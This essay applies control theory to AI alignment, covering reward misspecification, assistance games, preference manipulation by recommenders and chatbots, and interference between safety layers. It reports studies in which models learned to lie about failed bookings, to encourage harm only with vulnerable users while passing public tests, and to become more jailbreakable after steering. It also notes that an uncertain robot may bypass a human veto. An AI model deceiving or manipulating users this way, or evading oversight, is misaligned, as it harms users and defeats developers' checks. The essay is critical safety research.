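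*Via Negativa for AI Alignment* (2026) is more pessimistic. It argues that no amount of preference data can cure sycophancy, because a choice between two answers omits most of what the rater values but still makes it easy to learn that raters like agreement. It recommends training on what a model must not do instead. In control terms, this means keeping the model inside an acceptable region rather than always pushing for a higher score, which removes much of the pressure on the sensor. But somebody still has to judge which answers lie outside that region. Measurements by Shapira and colleagues also suggest that the paper's argument against preference data is too sweeping, since the reward models favoured the correction on most of their prompts.

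### Too vague to control, or too easy to need control

A reward model is an attempt to learn an objective that nobody can write down. The computer scientist Stuart Russell thinks the more basic problem is giving a machine a fixed objective at all. In *Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Control*, he describes the "standard model" of AI, in which people define an objective and the machine works out how to achieve it. He names control theory as one of several fields that follow this model, because control theorists minimise cost functions.

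Russell calls this model "unworkable as a foundation for further progress". He argues that people can seldom state their objectives completely and correctly outside artificial settings such as chess. A capable machine with a fixed objective would also have reason to acquire resources and defend itself against interference. On this view, a better optimiser makes things worse, as also happens in the table of three answers as β falls.

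As noted earlier, critics argue that developers with a reliable measure of the target could simply train towards it. They add that Goodhart's law applies unless the measurement is perfect, and that feedback can't repair a bad measurement. Together with Russell's objection, this implies that supporters of control theory can't use it without a measurable target and don't need it if they have one.

In practice, developers have measurements that are useful up to a point, and they need to know how far to optimize against them before measuring again. That is a question about feedback, and work on iterated RLHF and data budgets begins to answer it. But the critics are right that a controller relying on a biased sensor steers the system to the wrong state, as in the drift example, and that control theory has no method for finding out what people ought to want.

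### Machines that are unsure of the objective

Russell's alternative rests on three principles. The machine's only aim is to satisfy human preferences, it is initially uncertain what they are, and human behaviour is its ultimate source of information about them. Formally, this is an *assistance game*. In the basic form, a person and a robot act together to maximise one payoff function, which only the person knows. The robot starts with a probability for each possible payoff function and revises these probabilities as it watches the person.

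For instance, a robot assigns equal probability to its owner wanting tea or coffee. In its model, people reach for a mug 80% of the time when they want coffee and 20% when they want tea. If the owner reaches for a mug, the probability of coffee rises to 80% (own calculation). The owner, knowing that the robot is watching, may also reach for the mug to inform it. Russell emphasises this two-way influence, which is absent when a machine only studies recordings of human behaviour.

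A robot that is uncertain about what people want has a reason to let them stop it. Suppose a robot is considering booking a holiday for its owner. It estimates a 60% chance that the booking is worth 1 to the owner and a 40% chance that it is worth −2. Booking at once is worth −0.2 on average, and doing nothing is worth 0. If the robot proposes the booking first, the owner can allow it if it is good and veto it if it is bad, which raises the average to 0.6 (own calculations). Russell reports a general theorem by Dylan Hadfield-Menell and colleagues that an uncertain robot never loses by allowing a person to switch it off.

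The theorem assumes that the person knows what is best. If the owner makes the wrong decision 20% of the time, asking is still worth 0.32, so the robot should ask. But once the robot is more than 89% sure that the booking is good, it expects to do better by going ahead without asking (own calculations). A robot that has become confident for bad reasons would then bypass the veto that might have corrected it.

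An assistance game is still a control problem, despite Russell's criticism of control theory. The unknown payoff function is part of the state, the person's behaviour is a measurement of that hidden state, the robot's actions are the control input, and the cost function is the negative of the person's payoff. If the person follows a fixed rule, this is a partially observable Markov decision process, one of the tools Perrier recommends. If the person also adapts to the robot, it becomes a game, and Perrier recommends game theory too.

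Control theorists also know the main effect Russell relies on, which is that an action can be worth taking for what it reveals. This is partly why the separation principle fails in general for nonlinear systems. Russell points out that a machine can replace an uncertain objective with its average only if it will never learn more. In the holiday example, a robot that used the average would do nothing and get 0, while one that expected an answer would ask and get 0.6. So his objection is strong against control with a fixed cost function but hardly applies to control theory as a whole.

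Instead of a cost function, the designer now has to supply a starting probability for every possible payoff function and a rule connecting behaviour to preferences. If the robot starts by giving zero probability to what the owner actually wants, no evidence will ever raise that probability. For this reason, when Russell claims that a robot playing an assistance game benefits people, he limits the claim to robots whose initial beliefs meet certain conditions.

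He also lists open problems, such as what to do when people's preferences change or the machine can change them, and how to weigh different people's preferences against each other. An action worth 3 to one person and −2 to another has a total value of 1 if both count equally and −1 if the second counts double. The optimal controller depends on such weights, as it did on the weights given to error and effort in the one-variable problem. Neither an assistance game nor the Riccati equation determines them.

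### What behaviour cannot reveal

The rule that connects behaviour to preferences is hard to justify, as Stuart Armstrong and Sören Mindermann argue in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (2017). People don't always choose what they prefer, so their behaviour depends on both what they want and how well they pursue it, and an observer sees only the combined effect.

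In the Bradley–Terry model, a person who values tea v points more than coffee chooses tea with probability 1/(1 + exp(−kv)), where k measures how reliably the person acts on a preference. If the person chooses tea 73% of the time, then kv = 1. This fits a reliable person with a mild preference for tea (k = 2, v = 0.5) and an unreliable person with a strong one (k = 0.5, v = 2). It also fits a person who prefers coffee but tends to choose what he likes less (k = −1, v = −1). Observing more choices between tea and coffee would make the 73% estimate more precise but would not distinguish these cases (own calculations).

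In engineering terms, the preference is unobservable, like the temperature when a thermometer's scale is unknown and might even run backwards. Occam's razor, the advice to prefer the simplest explanation, doesn't settle the matter, because describing a perverse person who prefers coffee need not take longer than describing a sensible one who prefers tea. In the mug example, a robot that assumed perverse owners would conclude from the same movement that the owner probably wanted tea.

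Learning what people want is still not hopeless. Everybody assumes that other people more or less pursue their own good, which rules out the perverse case, but this assumption cannot be derived from the data. More detailed questions need further assumptions, for example about whether somebody who scrolls through videos until three in the morning enjoys it or can't stop. A developer who trains on such behaviour has taken a position on that question, even if nobody stated it. Control theory therefore cannot get a target from more precise measurement of behaviour without some prior view of when people are mistaken.

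Another objection is that even if we might be able to infer people's preferences, we shouldn't make them the target. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024), by Tan Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, argues that preferences represent human values poorly. It proposes that AI systems instead follow standards that suit their social role, such as general-purpose assistant, and that the people affected could agree on. A good doctor, for example, doesn't maximise the patient's satisfaction, and what people want from a doctor depends on norms that no ranking of outcomes captures.

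This is probably a better description of what developers want from an assistant than a reward model is. It changes where the target comes from, but developers still have to turn the standard into something a controller can measure. OpenAI already had such a standard in April 2025. Its *Model Spec*, a document on how its models should behave, explicitly discouraged sycophancy. OpenAI released the update anyway because it had no test that compared the model with that part of the document.

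### Planning for the worst reward

Perrier gives two replies to the objection from Goodhart's law. The first is that the law affects every method based on optimisation, not just formal control. That is true, but a proposed foundation for alignment ought to do better than its rivals on this point. The second is that control theory has methods for this problem, such as *minimax* optimisation, in which the designer chooses the action whose worst possible result is best.

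The two-answer example, in which the false answer scores 1 and the good answer scores 0, can serve as a test. Let their true values be −1 and 0. Suppose first that the designer knows only that any score may be wrong by up to 2 points. In the worst case, the false answer is worth −1 and the good answer −2, so the minimax choice is the false answer. Allowing for the same error in every score lowers them all equally and leaves their ranking unchanged.

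Minimax helps only if the designer knows that some scores are less reliable than others. Suppose the good answer is of a familiar kind, with an error of at most 0.2, and the false answer is unusual. If the designer allows for an error of 1.5 in the false answer's score, its worst case is −0.5, against −0.2 for the good answer, so minimax correctly picks the good one. If the designer allows for only 1.1, the false answer's worst case appears to be −0.1, so minimax picks it and guarantees a value of at least −0.1, although its real value is −1 (own calculations).

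RLHF's penalty already works this way. Maximising the average score minus β times the KL divergence is mathematically the same as preparing for an adversary who has inflated some of the scores. The adversary can inflate the score of an answer with original probability p by at most β · ln(1/p), so the method allows for the most inflation in the scores of rare answers. For the false answer, with p = 0.1, that limit is 1.15 points at β = 0.5 and 0.23 at β = 0.1. Its score is actually inflated by 2 points, so β would have to be at least 0.87 to allow for it (own derivation). Whoever sets β has to guess how wrong the reward model might be, and minimax theory doesn't improve that guess.

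Perrier does not explain how to obtain a bound on a reward model's error, but some progress is possible. Aouad and colleagues cite a 2023 result that a model trained on the best estimate of the reward can fail where one trained on a pessimistic estimate succeeds, if the comparisons cover the relevant answers well enough. They also cite evidence that using *ensembles*, or groups of reward models, reduces over-optimisation. Developers can use the models' lowest score, or treat disagreement between the models as a sign of uncertainty in the score.

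Such methods protect against errors that differ between reward models, but do little about errors that all the raters share, such as a liking for flattery.

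## What if the system changes the people who judge it?

People's judgements also change over time. An older idea in alignment research is to treat changing values as a disturbance, like the weather outside a heated house. Nobody can specify today what people will want in thirty years, but an AI system that keeps collecting evidence of what they want can follow the changes. Suppose a person's taste moves by 0.05 every month. A system that fixed its target at the start is off by 0.6 after a year, while one that removes half the measured gap each month is never more than 0.1 behind (own calculation).

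A controller can follow people's changing preferences if the changes come from somewhere else, but a chatbot or recommender system that somebody uses every day causes some of those changes itself. The person's preferences are then part of the state of the plant, and whatever the system shows or says is a control input that acts on them. The controller can therefore close the gap between what people want and what they get by changing either one.

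### Cheaper to change than to serve

A small example shows when it is cheaper to change what people want. (The numbers are invented, and all the results are own calculations.) A music service can play two kinds of music, 0 and 1. A listener's taste p starts at 0 and moves a fifth of the way towards whatever the service plays:

p(t+1) = p(t) + 0.2 · (a(t) − p(t)),

where a(t) is 0 or 1. Each round costs the squared gap between taste and music, (p − a)², and the service also pays a royalty of 0.5 whenever it plays 0.

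Playing 0 suits the listener perfectly but still gives a loss of 0.5 each round. The loss from playing 1 falls from 1 in the first round to 0.64 in the second and 0.41 in the third, as the listener gets used to it.

| Rounds | Total cost of always playing 0 | Total cost of always playing 1 | Taste after always hearing 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 1.00 | 0.20 |
| 4 | 2.0 | 2.31 | 0.59 |
| 5 | 2.5 | 2.48 | 0.67 |
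| 10 | 5.0 | 2.75 | 0.89 |

Over ten rounds, serving the existing taste has a total cost of 5.0, while always playing 1 has a total cost of 2.75. Changing the listener this way has the lower cost from five rounds on, even though the cost function has no term for influence. A listener surveyed at the end would be content. Lowering the royalty only increases the number of rounds needed before changing the listener has the lower cost. At a royalty of 0.05, that takes 56 rounds, so a controller that plans far enough ahead will change the listener even for a very small advantage.

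### Which self should count?

Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, gave this problem a general form. In an ordinary Markov decision process, the standard model of reinforcement learning, the next state depends on the present state s and the action a, and a fixed function gives the reward. Carroll and colleagues add a variable θ for the person's *cognitive state*, meaning the preferences, beliefs and moods that affect how the person judges events. An action can change θ as well as s, so the model needs the probability of each new pair,

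T(s′, θ′ | s, θ, a),

and a separate reward function for each θ. They call this a *dynamic-reward Markov decision process*. With θ in the state, a controller can predict how people will change. The designer still has to decide which θ should judge the result.

In Carroll and colleagues' first example, a recommender system can expose Bob to conspiracy theories. At first Bob rates this at −100, but it turns him into a conspiracy theorist who rates each further exposure at 100. If the system adds up the ratings as Bob gives them and plans at least three steps ahead, it gets a higher total by converting him. The original Bob would never want to see this material, even if he came to believe it, and most people would side with him. But the same numbers could describe a child who hates piano lessons and comes to love them, and many people would then side with the later self. As Carroll and colleagues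 point out, the mathematics is the same in both cases, so it can't determine which self is right.

They compare eight answers to the question and loosely match most of them with existing methods. The last column applies each answer to ten rounds of the music example. The calculations in that column are our own and assume that the listener's taste would stay at 0 without the service and that playing 0 counts as doing nothing.

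| Whose judgement counts | Methods that resemble it | Cheaper or permitted choice |
|---|---|---|
| The person at each moment | recommender systems trained by reinforcement learning | play 1 (2.75 against 5.0) |
| The person at the end | RLHF | play 1 (0.12 against 5.0) |
| The person at the start | learning a reward model once, then optimising it over long interactions | play 0 (5.0 against 10.0) |
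| The person as they would have become without the AI | some research on recommender systems | play 0 (5.0 against 10.0) |
| The person at each moment, but the AI may not alter how preferences develop | none (a new proposal) | play 0 |
| The person now, ignoring the future | recommender systems that choose one item at a time; RLHF | play 0 |
| One privileged set of preferences | methods that correct for people's biases | play 1 if the privileged taste is above 0.25 |
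| Every self the person could become, each with a veto | none (a new proposal, ParetoUD) | play 0 |

RLHF resembles the second answer because people rate a model's reply after reading it, so a reply that flatters or misleads them can raise its own rating. RLHF also resembles the short-sighted answer when training covers only one reply at a time.

Trusting the initial self works in the music example, but it can lock people into their present views. A therapy chatbot that optimised for what a patient wanted at the outset might keep encouraging unhealthy thoughts that he would otherwise have come to question. Trusting the initial self also doesn't rule out influence. In an example adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a man called Derek longs to be a poet but would hate the life. An assistant faithful to his initial preferences would make him a poet and keep him one even though he was unhappy.

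Adding up satisfaction at each moment can also favor influence that the person never prefers. Carroll and colleagues imagine a person who rates being left alone at 5 and being influenced at 0 in one state of mind, and at 25 and 20 in another. In both states, the person prefers being left alone. But influence produces the second state, where both scores are higher. Over ten steps, the optimal controller therefore influences the person nine times and scores 185 points, compared with 50 for never influencing them (own calculation). The total is meaningful only if scores from the two states are comparable.

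Making a system plan less far ahead does not always prevent harmful influence. Carroll and colleagues prove that, in simple cases where a person has two possible sets of preferences and cannot change back, a controller that plans far enough ahead will influence the person whenever this raises the long-run average reward. But short-sighted systems are the ones that favour clickbait, which attracts people at once and loses their trust later. Some systems also plan further ahead than they appear to. If a recommender system picks each video by the predicted length of the session, and its developers keep retraining it on the results, it can in ideal conditions approach the policy of a system that plans the whole session.

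The most cautious of the eight answers, ParetoUD, considers only policies π that satisfy

EU(π; θ) ≥ EU(doing nothing; θ) for every reachable θ,

where EU(π; θ) is the expected total reward of the policy as judged from θ. Among these, the designer chooses one that nobody could improve for one self without making it worse for another. The rule allows some influence. In one example, somebody is stuck between becoming a cook and becoming a teacher. The stuck self, the future cook and the future teacher all agree that either career is better than staying stuck, so the AI may encourage either.

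Usually, though, at least one self objects. A listener with a taste below 0.25 prefers music 0, so the original listener vetoes playing music 1 even once. Doing nothing always passes, because it is the baseline for comparison, and in Bob's case it is the only option that passes. Carroll and colleagues accept that this makes the criterion too conservative for many uses, but they add that if no action is unambiguously good, developers might reconsider whether to build the system.

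### What models learn from user feedback

*On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) tested whether ordinary training would produce manipulative strategies. Other language models played the users and supplied the feedback. The researchers repeatedly retrained Llama-3-8B-Instruct, now an old and small model, on the conversations with especially good or bad ratings.

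Harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds of training. When a booking tool failed and the user couldn't see the failure, the model learned to claim that the booking had succeeded, or to ask whether the user wanted to travel in such weather. The setting most like Bob's involved users who were unsure whether to try something harmful, such as smoking. The simulation gave those who went ahead a pleasant experience, which could raise their later ratings. The model learned to leave out the dangers, and many more users went ahead.

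The model could also target particular users. In one version of a therapy-style setting, only 2% of users would reward encouragement of harmful habits. The model learned to recognise these users from their backgrounds and encouraged the habits only with them. A developer who looked at its average behaviour would find harm in at most 2% of conversations. The model also scored the same on public tests of sycophancy and toxicity as it had before the training.

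Williams and colleagues tried to correct the problem by adding safety data, up to 75% of the training material. In the therapy setting, this did little to reduce the harmful behaviour but improved the model's scores on the public tests, which made the problem harder to detect. They also added a second sensor, another model that removed harmful conversations before training. In the booking setting, this stopped the lies, but the model learned to talk people out of booking instead, a subtler manipulation that the filter often missed.

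The researchers designed the simulated users to reward bad behaviour, so their experiment shows that training can find such a weakness if it exists, but not how common it is among real people. They found similar behaviour in Gemma 2 models with up to 27 billion weights.

Meta has since trained models on the reactions of real users. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) built a reward model that predicts which answers will receive a heart emoji. About 0.1% of messages receive one. They then trained a 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 3 on helpfulness, safety and predicted hearts. In a live test with at least a million prompts for each version, hearts rose by 9.7% when predicted hearts had a weight of 0.1 in training, and by 28% when the weight was 0.3. If the starting rate was 0.1%, the larger increase is about three extra hearts per 10,000 messages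 (own calculation).

Helpfulness scores fell further with the higher weight, and safety scores fell by similar amounts in both versions. When the researchers optimized too strongly for hearts, the model began adding endings such as "Bye! Sending Love!" People often send a heart as they leave a conversation, so the model had probably exploited an existing habit without changing what people wanted.

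*CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes a larger effort at Meta to make chat characters on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger more engaging. Seven of the eight versions released to the public increased engagement in week-long tests, by up to 8.8% in breadth and 19.4% in depth. Because behavioural data are noisy, the developers used trained annotators' preferences as the main reward. They also predicted whether a user would keep chatting or give a thumbs-up, but used these predictions only to select training examples. They regard the use of such signals in reinforcement learning as an open question.

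This protects the training from some of the noise in user behaviour. But the annotators were also choosing the more engaging answer, and a rise in engagement over a week could come from better conversation or from growing dependence. Nie and colleagues compare their method to climbing a hill whose shape they estimate as they go, but the hill itself moves during training if the conversations change the users.

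Competition may make such problems worse. In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) optimised models to win over simulated audiences. A 6.3% increase in sales came with 14.0% more deceptive marketing, and a 4.9% gain in vote share came with 22.3% more disinformation. On social media, a 7.5% increase in engagement came with 188.6% more disinformation, even though the models were told to stay truthful. These are relative increases, so the last figure could mean a rise from one post in 100 to about three (own calculation).

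These experiments are good evidence that optimising for approval can teach a model to exploit the people who give that approval. They are much weaker evidence about lasting changes in what people want, because they measured reactions, engagement and the content of messages.

### Constructive Alignment

If AI systems will change people's preferences whatever developers do, alignment might include controlling how the systems change them. *Constructive Alignment* (Kanwal and Tran, 2026) develops this idea from three axioms. The first is that preferences are layered. People have momentary wants, practical goals, commitments tied to their identity, and abstract values, and these can conflict. The second is that preferences change with age, circumstances and people's own choices.

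The third axiom is that people construct their preferences partly through interaction, including the interactions meant to measure them. For example, people are more likely to favour a medical treatment when they hear its survival rate than when they hear the equivalent death rate. In control terms, the sensor changes the state it measures. Kanwal and Tran also cite evidence about real users, which the chatbot experiments lack. In a randomised study before the 2018 American election, people who gave up Facebook became less politically polarised and reported greater well-being.

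Their model describes the world x, a person's preferences θ and the person's beliefs b as changing together:

(x(t+1), θ(t+1), b(t+1)) ~ P( · | x(t), θ(t), b(t), a(t), m(t)).

Here a is the AI's action, and m is the design of the interaction, such as the way an app presents options. Designers choose m, so the model separates the effect of the trained policy from the effect of the interface. The system tries to maximise an estimate of the person's true well-being over the whole course of events, subject to five constraints. (The symbols below are slightly simplified.)

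*Inner coherence* limits conflict between the layers of preference. If C(t) measures their disagreement at time t, and γ is a discount on later conflict, then

Σ γᵗ · C(t) ≤ ε₁.

Suppose a smoker would choose a cigarette with 90% probability if he followed his momentary wants, but with only 10% probability if he followed his long-term commitments. The Jensen–Shannon divergence, one of the measures Kanwal and Tran suggest, puts the disagreement between the two at 0.37 on a scale from 0 to 0.69 (own calculation). The system could reduce this disagreement by helping him quit or by persuading him to stop caring about his health.

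*Reflective endorsement* asks whether the person approves of the course of events τ when looking back from the final time T:

D(τ; θ(T)) ≤ ε₂,

where D measures dissatisfaction in hindsight. This doesn't distinguish between the two policies of the music service. After ten rounds of music 1, the listener is glad to have heard it, and after ten rounds of music 0, the listener is glad to have heard that.

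*Bounded influence* compares the person's expected preferences under the AI's policy π with those under a baseline policy π₀:

Δ(t) = distance between E[θ(t) | π] and E[θ(t) | π₀],

with two limits, Σ Δ(t) ≤ B and Δ(t) ≤ δ for all t. Kanwal and Tran intend the second to limit the speed of change, but as written it limits the distance from the baseline. A gap of 0.4 that opened overnight and one that opened over ten years both satisfy δ = 0.5. To limit speed, they would have to restrict how much the gap can grow from one step to the next.

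*Epistemic integrity* forbids the system to make people's factual beliefs less accurate. For every belief bⱼ that influences preferences,

E[error of bⱼ(t+1)] ≤ error of bⱼ(t).

If somebody gives a false claim a probability of 70%, the squared error is 0.49, and persuading them to lower it to 60% reduces the error to 0.36 (own calculation). The formula is stricter than its purpose requires, because it forbids any expected increase in error, whatever the cause. If a rumour is about to mislead somebody and the system can't prevent it, the formula rules out every policy.

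Under the last constraint, *empowerment under uncertainty*, the less certain the system is about what a person wants, the more it should keep that person's options open. The constraint has no formula of its own, but Kanwal and Tran mention the usual measure of empowerment, which is how much information a person's actions carry about what happens next. By this measure, four choices that reliably lead to four different outcomes give two bits of control, and four that all lead to the same outcome give none (own calculation).

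### Who sets the limits?

Among the four constraints with formulas, only bounded influence clearly stops the music service from changing its listener. The other three don't clearly do so because the service tells no lies, the listener ends up satisfied, and the listener has only a single taste, with no layers that could conflict. If the baseline is playing 0, the gap reaches 0.89 after ten rounds, and the gaps add up to 6.4. The service's policy is permissible if B = 7 and δ = 0.9, but not if B = 6 (own calculations).

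Kanwal and Tran describe these numbers as modelling decisions that involve moral commitments, but do not say who should choose them. They propose that requirements should become stricter as a system's influence grows. But a company that profits from changing its users would have reason to choose generous limits and a convenient baseline. Kanwal and Tran suggest that in education the right comparison might be a human tutor instead of no intervention. If a human disc jockey would have moved the listener's taste to 0.5, the service's final gap falls from 0.89 to 0.39 (own calculation).

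Even with agreed limits, somebody has to measure the gap. Kanwal and Tran acknowledge that preferences and beliefs are hidden and that the system must infer them from behaviour, feedback and language. As the tea and coffee example showed, the same behaviour can fit opposite preferences. Nobody can observe the baseline either, since it is what the same person would have wanted without the AI.

Randomised trials offer a partial solution. A company could withhold the system from some users and compare the two groups' answers to a survey, much as the Facebook study did. This would estimate the average influence, which is also what the constraint limits. But the average may not change if the system pushes half its users towards one political extreme and half towards the other.

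Targeted manipulation is almost as hard to detect. Suppose a system shifts 2% of its users by one standard deviation and leaves the rest alone. The average shift is 0.02 standard deviations. A trial with 10,000 people in each group would probably fail to detect it, because the standard error is about 0.014 standard deviations (own calculation). A developer would have to look for the vulnerable group, or limit the system's influence on each person rather than its average influence.

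Some people will object to any attempt to steer what others want, even with good measurements. Kanwal and Tran reply that influence is unavoidable and often welcome. Schools try to teach fairness and self-control, and public health campaigns try to make people less willing to smoke. This is a good reply to anyone who demands that AI systems have no influence, but a weaker defence of choosing a direction for that influence, because schools and health campaigns work in public and answer to voters, while a chatbot talks to each person in private.

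Limiting a system's influence on people's preferences also differs from giving it a target for those preferences. Bounded influence and epistemic integrity are mostly limits. Inner coherence is closer to a target, because a system might have to change a person whose wants and values conflict, as most people's sometimes do. Kanwal and Tran acknowledge that a baseline of no intervention is inadequate when existing preferences reflect addiction or discrimination, and that intervention may then be necessary, but someone would have to decide which preferences those are.

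A smoker who asks for help with quitting is an easier case, because he has authorised influence in one direction and can withdraw the request. Carroll and colleagues note that their model has no direct way to express preferences about being influenced, and suggest adding one. A designer could treat such requests as constraints that the user sets. But the requests are preferences too, so the designer would also have to stop the system from influencing what users request.

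## Can controls at different layers be combined in one design?

Developers usually combine several kinds of control in one product. They may train a model to refuse dangerous requests, give it written instructions, steer its activations and filter its answers. The forum post *can we make ai alignment framing less wrong* quotes a review of the field that calls this the standard strategy, a stack of techniques that "everyone admits are individually weak". The post argues that developers who can't explain why failures happen will keep patching the ones they see. Perrier hopes developers can use control theory to design the layers together instead, and he works through an example with two layers.

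### Training and output in one model

The lower layer is training. Let w(t) be the list of a model's weights after t updates, and u(t) the update that the developers choose:

w(t+1) = w(t) − u(t) + noise.

The noise comes from using a random batch of data for each update. The upper layer is the model's behaviour, which Perrier reduces to a single score, such as a toxicity rating:

y(t) = c·w(t) + noise.

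The *read-out* c lists the effect of each weight on the score. If w = (3, 1) and c = (0.5, 2), the score is 3.5 before noise (own calculation).

Each layer has a controller. In training, an optimal regulator is meant to pull the weights towards an aligned set w* by minimising a sum of squared distances from w* and squared updates. At the output, a safety layer makes a small correction δ to the score, with a penalty of ρδ². A Kalman filter estimates the weights from the scores, and the regulator acts on the estimate. Perrier uses the separation principle to conclude that the filter and the regulator are "jointly optimal".

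Some of the algebra needs correcting. The feedback as printed drives the weights to zero, so it should act on the distance from w* instead. The estimator also has a sign error that moves its estimate in the opposite direction from the weights. With one weight, and all costs and noise variances equal to 1, the printed loop is unstable and its errors grow by about 18% a step. With the right sign, it is stable (own calculations).

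A more serious problem is that the combined version leaves out the output correction, δ. The function it minimizes includes only the score, the weights and the training updates. This leaves one training loop with a noisy sensor, so the example doesn't show two controllers working together. Even in the version with separate layers, δ doesn't affect the next step's error, so choosing it requires no planning ahead. If e is the distance of the score from its target, the best correction is e/(1 + ρ) (own derivation).

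The model also assumes that developers know both w* and c. If they knew the aligned weights, they could copy them into the network and would need neither the filter nor the regulator. The filter's purpose is odd in any case, since developers can already read every weight. They don't know how the weights produce behaviour, which is what c is supposed to describe. In a real network, the effect of one weight depends on the others, so c would change during training.

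A small error in c can make the controller adjust the wrong weight. Suppose the true read-out is (1, 0.1) but the developers believe it is (1, 0). If the second weight drifts up by 1, the score rises by 0.1. Under the developers' read-out, only the first weight affects the score, so the controller lowers that weight by 0.1. The score is then back on target, but both weights are wrong (own calculation).

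### The weights that a score cannot reveal

The section on the case against control theory described two weights that drift apart while their sum, the only score, stays the same. The mathematics of the joint design also fails when changes like this don't affect the score.

A Kalman filter keeps track of how uncertain its estimate is, using a matrix P with the variance of each weight's error on the diagonal. Perrier uses the steady-state P, at which each score removes as much uncertainty as each update adds. For his plant, that condition reduces to

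P c cᵀ P / (cᵀ P c + σ²) = Σ,

where σ² is the variance of the noise in the score and Σ describes the noise in the weights. The left side is built from the single list Pc, so it can remove uncertainty in only one direction. If the noise acts in two or more directions, no P satisfies the equation (own derivation). A steady state needs at least as many independent scores as there are directions of noise. For a billion weights that all receive independent noise, that means a billion scores.

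Take two weights and a score that depends only on the first, so c = (1, 0). Let the noise in each weight have a variance of 0.01 per update, and the noise in the score a variance of 0.04. For the measured weight, the condition becomes

p² = 0.01(p + 0.04),

which gives p = 0.0256. For the unmeasured weight, it becomes 0 = 0.01. The table shows what happens if the developers know both weights exactly at the start (own calculations).

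| Updates so far | Variance of the predicted error, measured weight | Variance of the predicted error, unmeasured weight |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.010 | 0.01 |
| 2 | 0.018 | 0.02 |
| 5 | 0.025 | 0.05 |
| 100 | 0.026 | 1.00 |
| 10,000 | 0.026 | 100 |

An optimal design exists for any fixed number of updates, using a P that changes at every step. Perrier's cost function is a sum over a fixed number of steps, so he could have used it. But if the unmeasured weight starts on target, the filter's estimate of it never moves, so the optimal controller never corrects it. After 100 updates, the filter's prediction is typically off by 0.16 for the measured weight and by 1 for the unmeasured weight.

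Suppose the first weight governs how a model answers questions in an honesty test, and the second governs how it behaves during a long task that no test covers. Further training would hold the first weight in place and let the second drift, without changing the reported score. Random noise is as likely to improve the untested behaviour as to harm it, but reward hacking pushes in one direction. If each update also pushed the second weight by 0.01, a tenth of the typical random step, the push would add up to 100 after 10,000 updates, compared with about 10 from the noise (own calculation).

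Developers would do better if the two behaviours tended to change together. With a correlation of 0.9 between the noise in the two weights, the variance for the unmeasured weight grows by only 0.19 per 100 updates, and with perfect correlation it stops growing (own calculations). A test therefore protects an untested behaviour only to the extent that training changes both behaviours in a known way. *SteeringSafety* (2025) measures such links for steering across nine areas, including refusal, hallucination and bias. It calls them *entanglement* and treats them as a hazard, because steering one behaviour changes others. They are a hazard, but a stable, well-measured link would also let developers infer something about a behaviour they had not tested.

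### Filters that hide faults from training

If we put the output correction back into the model, we have to decide whether developers train on the score before or after the correction. Suppose 10% of a model's answers are bad and a filter removes 90% of those. Only about 1% of the answers users receive are then bad, so developers who train on users' ratings would conclude that the model has a fault rate of about 1%.

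Training on filtered answers can turn a working training loop into a failing one. In the drift example, misalignment grew by 20% a round, and a correction of half the measured error controlled it as long as the sensor picked up at least 40% of it. A filter that removes 90% of the evidence leaves the sensor only 10%, so misalignment grows by 15% a round. If the fault rate follows the same equation, it rises from 10% to 40% after ten rounds, while the rate that users see rises from 1% to only 4%. If the developers had trained on unfiltered answers, the underlying rate would have fallen to about 0.3% (own calculations).

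Developers should keep the unfiltered answers and train on them. They should also record how many answers the filter blocks, since that number rises before users notice a problem. A fall is harder to interpret, because the model may have improved or may have learned to write bad answers that the filter misses. The second possibility is a particular danger when the filter's classifier also supplies the training reward.

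### Controls that disturb each other

Controls can also interfere with each other by changing the same numbers inside the network. An early study of this, *Composable Interventions for Language Models* (Kolbeinsson, O'Brien and colleagues, 2024), tested 417 combinations of three kinds of change to a model: editing facts, removing hazardous knowledge, and compressing the model so that it needs fewer resources to run.

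The study measured how much the order of the changes mattered. In a hypothetical case where an edit works 90% of the time when compression comes first and 60% when it comes second, the order sensitivity is 0.3. The best order depended on the compression method. Compressing first was generally better when compression removed weights. Among methods that store weights with fewer digits, one worked better with editing first and another with compression first. Compression also made it harder to remove hazardous knowledge, and scores on a general knowledge exam were a poor guide to whether the combined changes had worked.

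Later work found the same problem between steering and safety training. In *Could Inference-Time Interventions Preserve Alignment?*, Li and Kasneci (2026) steered three small models on self-awareness, power-seeking and *corrigibility* (the willingness to accept correction). Jailbreaks succeeded more often after steering, even though none of these traits is obviously connected to them. The table gives the average success rate in percent.

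| | Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen2.5-14B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 24.5 | 9.0 | 1.5 |
| Steering | 35.0 | 26.8 | 12.5 |
| Steering, known refusal direction removed | 33.6 | 18.8 | 10.8 |
| Steering, with Li and Kasneci's correction | 15.7 | 7.5 | 2.3 |

The averages conceal some much larger effects. In the worst case for Llama, steering raised the success rate from 4.7% to 51.2%.

A steering vector can overlap with the directions in activation space that a safety-trained model uses to refuse requests. Earlier researchers had found one such direction, but removing it from the steering vector helped only a little, as the third row shows. Li and Kasneci instead search for the direction whose removal best restores refusals, under the constraints that the intended steering stays nearly as strong and the model doesn't refuse more harmless requests. After each step, the weight on a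 constraint rises in proportion to the violation, or falls if the constraint is met by a margin. This update is the integral action of a PID controller.

The correction also worked on kinds of attack the search had not used. But Li and Kasneci have no guarantee that the search finds the best direction or satisfies the constraints exactly. It can also protect only behaviour that somebody has chosen to measure.

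It would be better to predict interference before it happens, but the evidence conflicts on whether similarity between vectors predicts it. Li and Kasneci cite a finding that the damage to safety increases with the overlap between the steering vector and the refusal direction. *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering* (2026) cites evidence that similarity between vectors predicts interference poorly, and that behaviours still interfere after researchers make the vectors perpendicular. According to *A Low-Rank Subspace Analysis of LLM Interventions* (2026), the effects of targeted interventions spread because different behaviours share parts of the network's internal representation.

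Nonlinearity may also explain why perpendicular pushes can interfere. Suppose a later layer multiplies two activations, both equal to 1. Raising either one to 2 increases the product by 1, but raising both increases it by 3. A linear model of the plant would add the two separate effects and predict an increase of 2.

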